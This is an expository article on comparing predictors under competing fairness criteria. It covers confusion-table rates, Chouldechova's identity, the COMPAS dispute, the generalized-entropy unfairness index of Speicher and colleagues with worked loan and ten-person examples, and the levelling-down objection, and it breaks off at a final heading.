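# Comparing predictors that satisfy different fairness criteria: unified metrics and their limits

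## What it means for one predictor to be fairer than another

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions treat people fairly. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to decide whom to interview, and some US courts use them to help decide whom to release before trial. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, and a model that meets one often fails another, so it is hard to say which of two models is fairer. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces this difficulty to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

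A *predictor* is a rule that assigns each person a predicted label, 1 or 0. In lending, label 1 means that the applicant is predicted to repay, and the bank lends. Most research on fair predictors concerns what *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) calls outcome-based fairness. Researchers who take this approach judge a predictor from its predictions, the recorded outcomes and people's personal attributes, without considering how it makes its predictions. Research on *process fairness* instead examines how predictions are made, including which facts about a defendant people think a model may fairly use.

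The outcome-based approach lets an outsider test a secret model without opening it up, but outcomes alone are not always enough to identify the cause of a disparity. Kilbertus illustrates this with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a lower share of women than of men, but women had applied to the more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department they did slightly better than men. Direct discrimination and a difference in department choice can produce the same statistics.

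### A loan example

*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives the example of a bank with 100 loan applicants, 60 from an orange group and 40 from a blue group. If the bank lent to all of them, 40 orange and 20 blue applicants would repay. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive, so the base rates are 0.67 for orange and 0.50 for blue. Each group has a confusion table with four cells, one for each combination of the model's prediction and the outcome.

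| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (model expects repayment, applicant would repay) | 28 | 8 |
| False negatives (model expects default, applicant would repay) | 12 | 12 |
| False positives (model expects repayment, applicant would default) | 8 | 4 |
| True negatives (model expects default, applicant would default) | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

A real bank never has all the data in the table, because it does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In this example, we assume those outcomes are known.

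Everything else is division, and the fairness criteria differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Rate | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate: positive predictions among all members | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| False negative rate (FNR): refusals among those who would repay | 12/40 = 0.30 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate (FPR): acceptances among those who would default | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
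| Positive predictive value (PPV): those who would repay among the accepted | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

### The group criteria

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates across groups. The bank's model fails it, with acceptance rates of 0.60 and 0.30. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to the criterion. First, a bank could meet it by accepting creditworthy people in one group and uncreditworthy people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. Second, when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, because that predictor accepts each group at its base rate.

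Hardt and colleagues propose *equalized odds* instead, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The loan model violates both conditions in the orange group's favor. Creditworthy orange applicants are refused half as often as creditworthy blue ones, and orange applicants who would default get loans twice as often as their blue counterparts. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal false negative rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

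*Predictive parity* requires that, among the people the model accepted, the same share repay in each group, i.e. that PPV be equal. (Some authors also require the equivalent for refusals.) Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, describes the difference between error rates and predictive value as one of viewpoint. A defendant wants to know the chance that a test will flag an innocent person, which is an error rate, while a judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know the chance that the flag is right, which is a predictive value.

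Many predictors first compute a score between 0 and 1 and then accept everyone above a cutoff. A score is *calibrated* within groups if, in each group, 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 have the positive outcome, and likewise for every other score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cutoff, because one group's accepted members may cluster just above the cutoff and the other's well above it.

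A predictor either meets or fails each of these criteria. A *fairness metric* measures how far the predictor is from meeting a criterion. Kilbertus mentions two common metrics, the difference between the groups' rates and their ratio. For demographic parity in the loan example, the difference is 0.30 and the ratio is one half.

### Individual fairness

All of the above compares group averages, and an average can hide a good deal of arbitrary treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from pairs of people. Their principle is that a predictor should treat similar individuals similarly, and they make it exact as follows. Let d(x, y) be the distance between persons x and y, a number for how different they are with respect to the task at hand. Let M be a predictor that may use chance, so that Mx is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes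 for x. With D as a measure of distance between two such sets of probabilities, the predictor is individually fair if, for every pair,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose two loan applicants are 0.1 apart in creditworthiness. With the simplest choice of D, their chances of getting the loan can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Two applicants at distance zero must have the same chance.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply it and the public to debate it. A bank that gives everyone the same chance of a loan trivially satisfies the condition for any d. The condition guarantees demographic parity only if the groups as a whole are close to each other under d.

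### Why the group criteria collide

One might hope to avoid choosing among the group criteria by meeting them all. Chouldechova showed with a short piece of algebra why that usually fails. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the pN people who would repay, the model accepts a share of 1 − FNR, so there are (1 − FNR)pN true positives. Of the (1 − p)N people who would default, it accepts a share equal to the FPR, which makes FPR(1 − p)N false positives. PPV is the share of true positives among all acceptances, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two counts into that ratio and solving for FPR gives

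FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity holds in every group for every predictor that accepts at least some people who would repay. It contains four quantities, one of which, the base rate p, is outside the designer's control. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

For example, suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If the base rate in one group is 0.5, 500 people would repay, and the model accepts 350 of them. A PPV of 0.6 means these 350 are 60 percent of all acceptances, so the model also accepts about 233 of the 500 people who would default, an FPR of 0.47. If the base rate in the other group is 0.3, the model accepts 210 of the 300 who would repay and 140 of the 700 who would default, an FPR of 0.20. Retraining the model cannot close this gap while PPV and FNR stay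 equal across the groups.

The conflict has two standard exceptions. It disappears if the base rates are equal or if the predictor is perfect, since a perfect predictor has an FPR and FNR of zero and a PPV of one in both groups. The identity also allows a third case, though it is rare in lending. A predictor that makes no false positives has a PPV of one and an FPR of zero in every group, and its FNRs can be equal too.

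Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. They ask for calibration within groups and for two balance conditions: people with the positive outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people with the negative outcome. A score can meet all three conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. It can nearly meet them only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

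*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how large the conflict between fairness criteria is in a fairly ordinary case. It applies a single cutoff of 0.50 to a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. The predictive values are close, at 73.1 and 68.5 percent, but the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent, and the false negative rates are 28.2 and 52.6 percent.

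Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group's acceptance rate is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their acceptance rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). With unequal base rates, that product is zero only when 1 − FNR equals FPR, meaning that people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would default. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, and their invented mortgage example includes such a predictor. In the example, 33 percent of experienced workers and 10 percent of young workers repay on time. The model preselects 30 percent of the good payers and 30 percent of the bad payers in each group, so it meets both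 criteria but selects good payers no better than a lottery would.

Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together, but Garg and colleagues show that the model must then accept creditworthy people in each group at a rate inversely proportional to the group's base rate. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a model that accepts 60 percent of the creditworthy people in the second group can accept only 36 percent of those in the first. If predictive parity must also cover refusals, the two criteria generally cannot both be met when base rates differ.

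### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that gives criminal defendants a risk score for reoffending. A positive label here means that the tool predicts a new offence, so a false positive harms the defendant. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score (48 percent, against 28 percent of black defendants).

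Northpointe replied that its tool satisfied predictive parity, and ProPublica's tables largely support this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. A response to ProPublica, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that the report relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in the tool.

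Each side was right by its own criterion. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates. If both groups had COMPAS's overall PPV (0.61) and overall FNR (37 percent), the identity would still give false positive rates of about 42 percent for black and 26 percent for white defendants, a gap due to the base rates alone. The actual gap was wider because the false negative rates also differed.

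Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1 percent; a simple correction lowers it to 36.2 percent. The error affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's central finding.

### From criteria to rankings

Miconi concludes from such results that when base rates differ, a critic can portray any imperfect predictor as unfair by choosing the right measure. Another such measure compares the share of each group labelled high risk with the share that reoffended. By this measure, COMPAS overpredicted reoffending among black defendants (58.8 percent were labelled high risk and 51.4 percent reoffended) and underpredicted it among white defendants (34.8 percent were labelled high risk and 39.3 percent reoffended).

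No checklist of criteria, however long, can certify a predictor as fair. Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups differ in their data, a predictor that passes any finite checklist will still fail some further criterion, even if base rates are equal. But the theorem covers any statistical difference between the groups, and the failed criterion may be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about.

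If every realistic predictor violates some fairness criterion, predictors can still be compared by the size of their violations. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that the concerns behind the criteria come in degrees, since a large imbalance in error rates is worse than a small one. For scores calibrated across the whole population, they take a suitably weighted sum of two kinds of violation, miscalibration between groups and differences between groups in average score among people with the same outcome. This sum equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a number that reflects how differently the groups are spread over the two outcomes. They call this product the "total unfairness budget". A correction that leaves the error unchanged therefore only moves unfairness from one kind to the other. The budget alone can't rank predictors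 by fairness, because violations in opposite directions cancel out in the sum.

Suppose that the bank in the loan example could replace its model with model A or model B. Model A accepts 24 of the 40 creditworthy orange applicants and 12 of the 20 creditworthy blue ones, along with 6 future defaulters from each group. It meets equalized odds exactly but fails predictive parity, with PPVs of 0.80 for orange applicants and 0.67 for blue ones. Model B accepts 30 creditworthy orange applicants and 12 creditworthy blue ones, along with 10 orange and 4 blue future defaulters. Its PPV is 0.75 in both groups, but its error rates are unequal. Each model meets one criterion and fails the other, so counting criteria doesn't show which is fairer. The choice is harder still because both models refuse 8 creditworthy blue applicants. Model A achieves its equality by refusing 6 more creditworthy orange applicants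 than model B does, which leaves no creditworthy blue applicant better off.

Researchers have taken four approaches to deciding which predictor is fairer. In 2018, Speicher and colleagues proposed scoring how well the prediction treats each person and preferring the predictor whose scores are less unequal, as measured by an inequality index of the kind economists apply to incomes. Economists and computer scientists who start from welfare object that equality can come from making people worse off, so they rank predictors by both how much benefit they produce and how it is distributed. Others measure how far each predictor falls short of each familiar fairness criterion, then either combine the scores into a single number or present them side by side. Still others decline to rank predictors until they know what the predictions are for and what harm a mistake does to the person it affects.

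## Measuring unfairness as inequality: the proposal of Speicher and colleagues

Economists compare unequal income distributions using an inequality index, a number that is zero when everyone has the same income and grows as incomes spread apart. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply the same tool to predictors. A *benefit function* assigns each person a number for how much they benefit from the prediction, and an inequality index turns the list of benefits into one score. The predictor with the lower score counts as less unfair.

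The method is meant to improve on the most common measure of unfairness, the difference between two groups' rates. In slides for a talk on the paper, Speicher and colleagues ask how such a difference should account for groups of unequal size, more than two groups, or labels with more than two values. Some training methods come with their own measure of unfairness, but a measure designed for one kind of model cannot be used for another, whereas an index of benefits works for any predictor. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, count it as an advantage that an auditor can compute the index from only the recorded and predicted labels.

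### From predictions to benefits

With two labels, there are only four combinations of true and predicted label, so a benefit function consists of four numbers. Speicher and colleagues choose the numbers to suit the criterion of interest. A dash in the table means that the calculation leaves out people with that combination.

| Criterion | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
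|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal false positive rates | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Predictive parity | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| The equivalent of predictive parity for refusals | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Individual fairness (the paper's own version) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In every row but the last, a group's average benefit is a familiar rate, such as the group's acceptance rate in the demographic parity row. The criterion holds exactly when the group averages are equal, so the inequality between them measures how far a predictor is from meeting it.

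The rows also reflect different views of what a good outcome is. A defendant prefers a low-risk label whether or not it is correct, as in the demographic parity row. Society benefits more from correct labels, as in the equal accuracy row. A false positive is therefore worth 1 in the demographic parity row and 0 in the equal accuracy row, and someone has to decide which view applies before measuring unfairness.

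The last row is the paper's own proposal for individual fairness, which requires that people who deserve similar outcomes receive similar outcomes. Its formula is

benefit = predicted label − recorded label + 1.

A creditworthy applicant whom the bank refuses gets a benefit of 0, anyone with a correct prediction gets 1, and an applicant who gets a loan and defaults gets 2. "Benefit" here means how favorable the decision is relative to the person's recorded label, not money or well-being. A future defaulter whom the bank refuses therefore has the same benefit as a good payer whom it accepts, because each got the decision that matches their label. The added 1 keeps benefits from being negative, since many inequality indices cannot handle negative values. The paper leaves open whether other values would suit a given application better.

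### The inequality index

Most inequality indices that economists use satisfy four principles, and Speicher and colleagues argue that a measure of unfairness should satisfy them too. Under *anonymity*, the score stays the same if two people swap benefits. Under *population invariance*, copying the whole population does not change it. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, give the example of two people with wealth of 5 and 10, who are as unequal as four people with 5, 10, 5 and 10. The *transfer principle* requires the score to fall when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided the two do not change places. *Zero-normalization* sets the score at zero when everyone has the same benefit.

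The index the paper adopts has two further properties. *Scale invariance* means that doubling or halving every benefit leaves the score unchanged. *Subgroup decomposability* means that, for any division of the population into groups, the score is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the index computed after replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the scores inside the groups.

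The *generalized entropy index* has all six properties. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and average benefit μ, it is

E = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1],

where the sum runs over all n people. The parameter α controls which part of the distribution matters most, and high values make the index sensitive to differences among the people with the largest benefits. At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so logarithmic versions due to the economist Henri Theil take its place. The paper's experiments use α = 2, at which the index equals the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their average.

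To split the index, let w be a group's share of the population and r its average benefit divided by the average for everyone. Then

between-group part = Σ w(r^α − 1)/(α(α − 1)),

within-group part = Σ w × r^α × (the group's own score),

and both sums run over the groups. Existing group criteria concern only the between-group part, and the paper proves that minimizing this part alone can raise the total.

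In the loan example, the bank accepts 60 percent of orange and 30 percent of blue applicants. With the demographic parity benefits and α = 2, the between-group part is 0.047. It would be zero if the acceptance rates were equal.

Unlike a simple difference in rates, the between-group part depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose that group A contains 70 percent of the people with a recorded label of 0 and group B the other 30 percent. One predictor has a false positive rate of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and a second predictor has these rates swapped. The difference is 0.2 for both, but Speicher and colleagues calculate a between-group part of 0.06 for the first predictor and 0.04 for the second. They present the dependence on group size as an improvement, since group sizes matter for accuracy and earlier measures of unfairness ignored them. But the second predictor, which gets the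 better score, puts the smaller group at a disadvantage. Someone mainly concerned about the treatment of minorities may not want a measure that rates this predictor as fairer.

The paper supports its choice of index with a theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks, stating that generalized entropy is the only differentiable family of inequality indices that is invariant to population and scale. As stated, this is false, because adding the index at α = 2 to the index at α = 3 gives another differentiable index that has both properties but is not in the family. The missing condition is decomposability. In *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (1980), Shorrocks starts with measures that split into a weighted sum of group scores plus a between-group part, and derives that the ones that do not depend on average income form a one-parameter family. In *Inequality Decomposition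 by Population Subgroups* (1984), he weakens the condition, requiring only that overall inequality can be calculated from the size, average and inequality of each group. He shows that any index that allows this is a monotonic transformation of an additively decomposable one.

The correction affects how much the theorem proves. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, points out that the Gini coefficient, one of the most common measures of income inequality, also satisfies anonymity, population invariance, the transfer principle and scale invariance. Generalized entropy results from adding a further requirement: if inequality rises inside one group and nothing else changes, overall inequality must rise, however people are grouped. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use generalized entropy for studying how unfairness divides between and within groups, as the paper does. Someone who wants only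 a single overall score has many other indices to choose from.

### A ten-person example

The paper illustrates the method with two predictors, C1 and C2, and ten people in three groups.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | red | red | green | green | green | green | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| Recorded label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
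| C1: prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C1: benefit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2: prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2: benefit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

C1 accepts half of each group, so it meets demographic parity, but it fails the other group criteria in the benefit table. C2 fails all of them.

Because the average benefit is 1 under both predictors, the index at α = 2 is half the amount by which the average squared benefit exceeds 1. For C1 the squares add up to 14, so the score is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2. For C2 they add up to 16 and the score is 0.3, so C2 is more unfair by this measure.

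The score of C1 splits as follows. The average benefit is 1 in the red group, 1.25 in the green group and 0.75 in the blue group, and the groups make up 20, 40 and 40 percent of the population. The between-group part is half of (0.2 × 1² + 0.4 × 1.25² + 0.4 × 0.75² − 1), or 0.025. Inside the groups, the red members have equal benefits and contribute nothing. The green group's own score is 0.22 with a weight of 0.625, and the blue group's is 0.167 with a weight of 0.225. Together they contribute 0.175, so seven eighths of C1's measured unfairness lies within the groups. (One figure in the paper prints C1's benefits the wrong way round, with 2 for a false negative and 0 for a false positive. The split comes out the same in this case.)

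### What the overall score depends on

The ten-person example is an easy test because accuracy alone would rank C1 above C2. C1 wrongly refuses two people and wrongly accepts two, while C2 makes three errors of each kind. Writing the index in terms of the errors can show what it adds to an error count.

Let f be the share of the whole population who are false positives and m the share who are false negatives. A share f has benefit 2, a share m has benefit 0, and everyone else has benefit 1. The average benefit is then 2f + (1 − f − m) = 1 + f − m, and the average squared benefit is 4f + (1 − f − m) = 1 + 3f − m. Putting these into the formula at α = 2 gives

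E = ½ × [(1 + 3f − m)/(1 + f − m)² − 1].

The overall score does not depend on anything else about the predictor, such as which group the errors fall on or which facts about a person led to them. When false positives and false negatives are equally common, as in the ten-person example, the formula reduces to half the error rate. The scores in that example therefore differ only because C1 misclassifies 40 percent of people and C2 misclassifies 60 percent.

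The index departs from the error rate when one kind of error is more common than the other. The same formula can take the form

E = [f + m − (f − m)²] / [2(1 + f − m)²].

Swapping f and m leaves the numerator, which is the variance of the benefits, unchanged. But false positives raise the average benefit, which increases the denominator, while false negatives lower both. A predictor that is wrong about 10 percent of people scores 0.056 when all its errors are false negatives and 0.037 when they are all false positives. More generally, replacing false negatives with the same number of false positives always lowers the score.

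The slides by Speicher and colleagues contain an example of this. Two predictors each make four errors among eleven people. In a group of four, two of whom deserve acceptance, one predictor refuses everyone and the other accepts everyone. Outside that group, each makes one mistaken refusal and one mistaken acceptance. Their unfairness scores are 0.25 and 0.12, so the predictor that errs on the side of acceptance is rated about half as unfair, with the same accuracy. Many people would agree with that ranking in a bail case, where a mistaken refusal keeps someone in jail who would have done no harm. But the ranking is still a moral judgment about the two kinds of error, and it depends on the index's formula as well as the benefit table.

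The dependence on error counts has a drawback in the loan example, because the overall score does not improve when the bank replaces its current model with Model A. The current model refuses creditworthy blue applicants twice as often as creditworthy orange ones, while Model A equalizes both error rates across the groups. Both models wrongly refuse 24 of the 100 applicants and wrongly accept 12, so both score 0.223. Model B, which meets predictive parity, wrongly refuses 18 and wrongly accepts 14. It scores 0.173, so the index ranks it as the fairest of the three.

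The between-group part is only slightly higher for the current model (0.0028) than for model A (0.0021). Jin and colleagues explain why model A's value can be above zero even though it meets equalized odds. With the individual benefits, two groups have the same average when false positives minus false negatives, as a share of the whole group, is the same in both. Equalized odds guarantee this if the base rates are equal, but in the loan example they are not. A larger share of orange applicants are creditworthy, so under model A a larger share of them are also wrongly refused.

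### Accuracy and overall unfairness

A perfect predictor gives everyone a benefit of 1, so its index is zero. Proposition 3.1 in Speicher and colleagues gives a converse for any family of predictors that contains, for each member, the predictor that reverses all its labels. If some member of such a family has zero unfairness, then some member makes no errors. The proof uses the fact that zero unfairness means everyone has the same benefit. If that benefit is 1, the predictor is perfect. Otherwise it is wrong about everyone, so the reversed predictor is right about everyone.

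This might suggest that the way to reduce unfairness is to reduce errors. Proposition 3.2 shows that the advice can fail when perfect prediction is out of reach. Imagine applicants who are identical on paper, of whom a share p, less than half, would repay. The most accurate predictor refuses them all. A share p then has benefit 0 and the rest have benefit 1. The proof changes this distribution in two steps:

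1. Double every benefit, so that the values are 0 and 2. By scale invariance, the index stays the same.
2. Take one unit from some of the people with 2 and give it to an equal number of people with 0, so that all of them end up with 1. By the transfer principle, the index falls.

If a share p(1 − p) of the population gives up a unit, the result is the same as that of a lottery that accepts each applicant with probability 1 − p. The lottery makes more errors than refusing everyone, but it is less unfair by any index that satisfies the transfer principle and is invariant to population and scale.

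In Example A.1 of the paper, the least unfair policy for these applicants at α = 2 is to accept everyone. The closed form gives the following values when one applicant in ten would repay.

| Policy | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 90% | 0.056 |
| Accept each applicant with probability 0.9 | 18% | 0.028 |
| Accept everyone | 10% | 0.012 |

As p gets smaller, the ratio of the most accurate predictor's accuracy to the least unfair predictor's accuracy grows without limit. Similarly, in the loan example, accepting all 100 applicants would give an unfairness score of 0.061, compared with 0.173 for model B, but the bank would make 40 bad loans instead of 14.

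This preference comes from scale invariance. When the bank refuses everyone, the benefits are 0 and 1, and when it accepts everyone, they are 1 and 2. The gap is one unit in both cases, but it is a smaller proportion of the average in the second. Cowell describes an alternative condition, that adding the same amount to every income leaves inequality unchanged, and notes that the variance satisfies it. The variance of the benefits is p(1 − p) under either policy, so the two policies would rank equally. Proportions make sense for incomes because an income of zero means no money, but the position of zero on the benefit scale depends on the 1 that the formula adds only to avoid negative numbers.

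Speicher and colleagues tested how accuracy relates to unfairness on two data sets. Adult covers 44,434 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The other is ProPublica's data on 5,786 defendants, with label 1 for those who did not reoffend within two years. On each data set they trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest, ranked people by their predicted chance of a positive label, and refused a growing share from the bottom of the ranking. They compared the models with a hypothetical oracle that ranks everyone correctly.

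The oracle's unfairness fell to zero and its accuracy reached 100 percent at the same point, when it had refused exactly the people with a negative label (about 75 percent in the Adult data and 45 percent in the COMPAS data). For the real models, unfairness was lowest when they accepted everyone and kept rising as they refused more people, while accuracy first rose and then fell.

The two ends of these curves can be calculated from the closed form without training a model. With 55 percent positive labels, as in the COMPAS data, accepting everyone gives a score of about 0.06 and refusing everyone gives about 0.61. The three models trained for accuracy classified about 65 to 67 percent of defendants correctly and had scores between 0.134 and 0.151. Labelling every defendant low risk would be correct about 55 percent of the time and have less than half the unfairness of any of these models.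 The random forest had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest unfairness of the three. Its score is below half its error rate, so it must have made more false positives than false negatives.

Jin and colleagues used the index to train predictors as well as to evaluate them. They tried to minimize errors subject to an upper limit on the index, with benefits measured on a somewhat different scale. Errors became more common on the Adult data as they tightened the limit, and the COMPAS results were similar. In these experiments the method could only move the cutoff of a logistic regression or mix several cutoffs at random, so a more flexible method might achieve a better trade-off between errors and the index. They also proved that the index in a large random sample is probably close to its value in the whole population, which matters to an auditor who sees only some of the cases.

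### Merit and similarity

Speicher and colleagues offer their index as an improvement on the individual fairness criterion of Dwork and colleagues, which requires a predictor to treat similar people similarly. They object to the criterion's form, because it gives only a yes or a no and violates anonymity by depending on people's features. They also object that it ignores merit. A court that releases every defendant satisfies it, although only those who will return for their hearings and commit no crime deserve release. A predictor that satisfies the criterion also still satisfies it when every label is reversed, so a court could count as fair while releasing exactly the defendants who will violate their conditions.

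The yes-or-no objection is the easiest to answer. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) turn the criterion into a number. For each pair of people, they divide the difference in predictions by the distance between the two, then take the 99th percentile of these ratios. This still requires choosing a distance, which they say generally takes deep knowledge of the application. For simplicity, they use the ordinary geometric distance between people's recorded features. The inequality index has the practical advantage of not requiring this choice.

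The objections about merit partly apply to the index itself. Releasing every defendant does not earn a perfect score, but in the COMPAS experiment it matched the best score of any real model. Reversing a perfect predictor raises the index from zero, as it should. But a court that detains exactly the defendants who deserve release and releases the rest gives the two groups benefits of 0 and 2, respectively, while a court that detains everyone gives them 0 and 1. The first court's benefits are double the second's, so by scale invariance both courts have the same score, even though the first gets every case wrong.

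These objections reflect a disagreement about what fairness to individuals is. When a bank refuses a set of applicants who are identical on paper, it treats them alike, which is fair by the standard of Dwork and colleagues as long as the distance reflects what is on paper. The index is still above zero, because some of the applicants would have repaid. It therefore partly measures the bank's lack of information. That is a defect if fairness depends on what the bank could have known when it decided. It is less clearly a defect from the standpoint of a creditworthy applicant who was refused a loan that others with the same record of repayment received.

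### Recorded labels as a measure of desert

The individual benefit compares a prediction with what the person deserves. Speicher and colleagues assume that the labels in the training data reflect the truth and that each person therefore deserves their recorded label. Their measure depends heavily on this assumption, and their own data give reason to doubt it. They describe the COMPAS label as whether a defendant commits a crime within two years, while Jin and colleagues describe it as rearrest, which is closer to what the data contain. An offender whom the police never catch has the same label as someone who committed no crime. If the police watch one group more closely than another, the labels will differ between the groups even when their conduct does not.

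The choice of label can reverse the ranking of two predictors. In an invented example, 40 people reoffend in each of two groups of 100 defendants, and the police arrest 36 of them in one group and 20 in the other. One predictor flags exactly the people who will be arrested, and another flags exactly the people who will reoffend. With arrest as the label, the first predictor scores zero and the second 0.068. With reoffending as the label, the first scores 0.042 and the second zero. An auditor who has only the arrest records would call the first predictor perfectly fair, though it reproduces the difference in policing.

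Accurate labels would not remove the difficulty entirely. A borrower who defaults because a factory closed is correctly labeled 0 but did not necessarily deserve to be refused a loan. A bank would also have to guess the labels of the applicants it refused to compute the index for everyone.

Bad labels distort the index, but they also distort most of the alternatives, including equalized odds and predictive parity, which depend on recorded labels too. Anyone who distrusts the labels can choose the demographic parity row of the benefit table, which uses predictions alone. But this choice removes the link to merit. With those benefits, a court that releases every defendant has an unfairness of exactly zero, which is the same result that Speicher and colleagues criticize in the work of Dwork and colleagues.

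## Judging predictors by the welfare they produce

An inequality index is zero whenever everyone receives the same benefit, however small. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) argue in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* that a comparison of predictors should also consider how well off people are. Hoda Heidari and Krishna Gummadi worked on both this paper and the inequality proposal of Speicher and colleagues.

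Their main example compares four distributions of benefits among five people. The benefits could be salaries set by four different models.

| Distribution | Benefits | Average benefit | Inequality index (α = 2) | Average square root of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
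| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.996 |

The last column is one of the paper's proposed welfare measures, and higher values are better. The inequality index and the welfare measure both rank A above B and C above D. But the inequality index ranks A above D because A is more equal, while the welfare measure ranks D above A. Moving from A to D lowers one person's benefit by 2.5 percent and raises the other four people's benefits by between 12.5 and 62.5 percent. A and C both get a perfect score on the inequality index, although everyone is better off under C.

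### Levelling down

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Taking from people who have more makes a distribution more equal even if nobody else gains. The choice between A and D is not a pure case of levelling down, because one person does slightly better under A. But if A gave everyone 0.78, nobody would prefer it to D, and A would still have the better inequality score.

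Metrics that compare groups have the same weakness. In the loan example, the bank accepts 36 of 60 orange applicants and 12 of 40 blue ones. It could meet demographic parity by refusing 18 of the accepted orange applicants, which would make both acceptance rates 30 percent without giving any blue applicant a loan. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) shows why the metric doesn't reflect this by writing demographic parity as a welfare function, equal to one minus the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. The function reaches its maximum whether the bank accepts 90 percent of each group or nobody.

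Whether a change levels down can depend on what counts as a benefit. Model A, which meets equalized odds, refuses a larger number of creditworthy orange applicants than model B and accepts no additional creditworthy blue ones. If only creditworthy applicants matter, choosing model A over model B is pure levelling down. But model A also lends to two more blue applicants who would default. Speicher and colleagues count such a loan as a benefit, and with their numbers the blue group's average benefit is 0.95 under model A and 0.90 under model B.

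Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that strict equality has become the default in research on fair predictors. They illustrate levelling down with cancer screening. If a hospital equalizes detection rates by missing more cancers in one group, patients in the other group gain nothing.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

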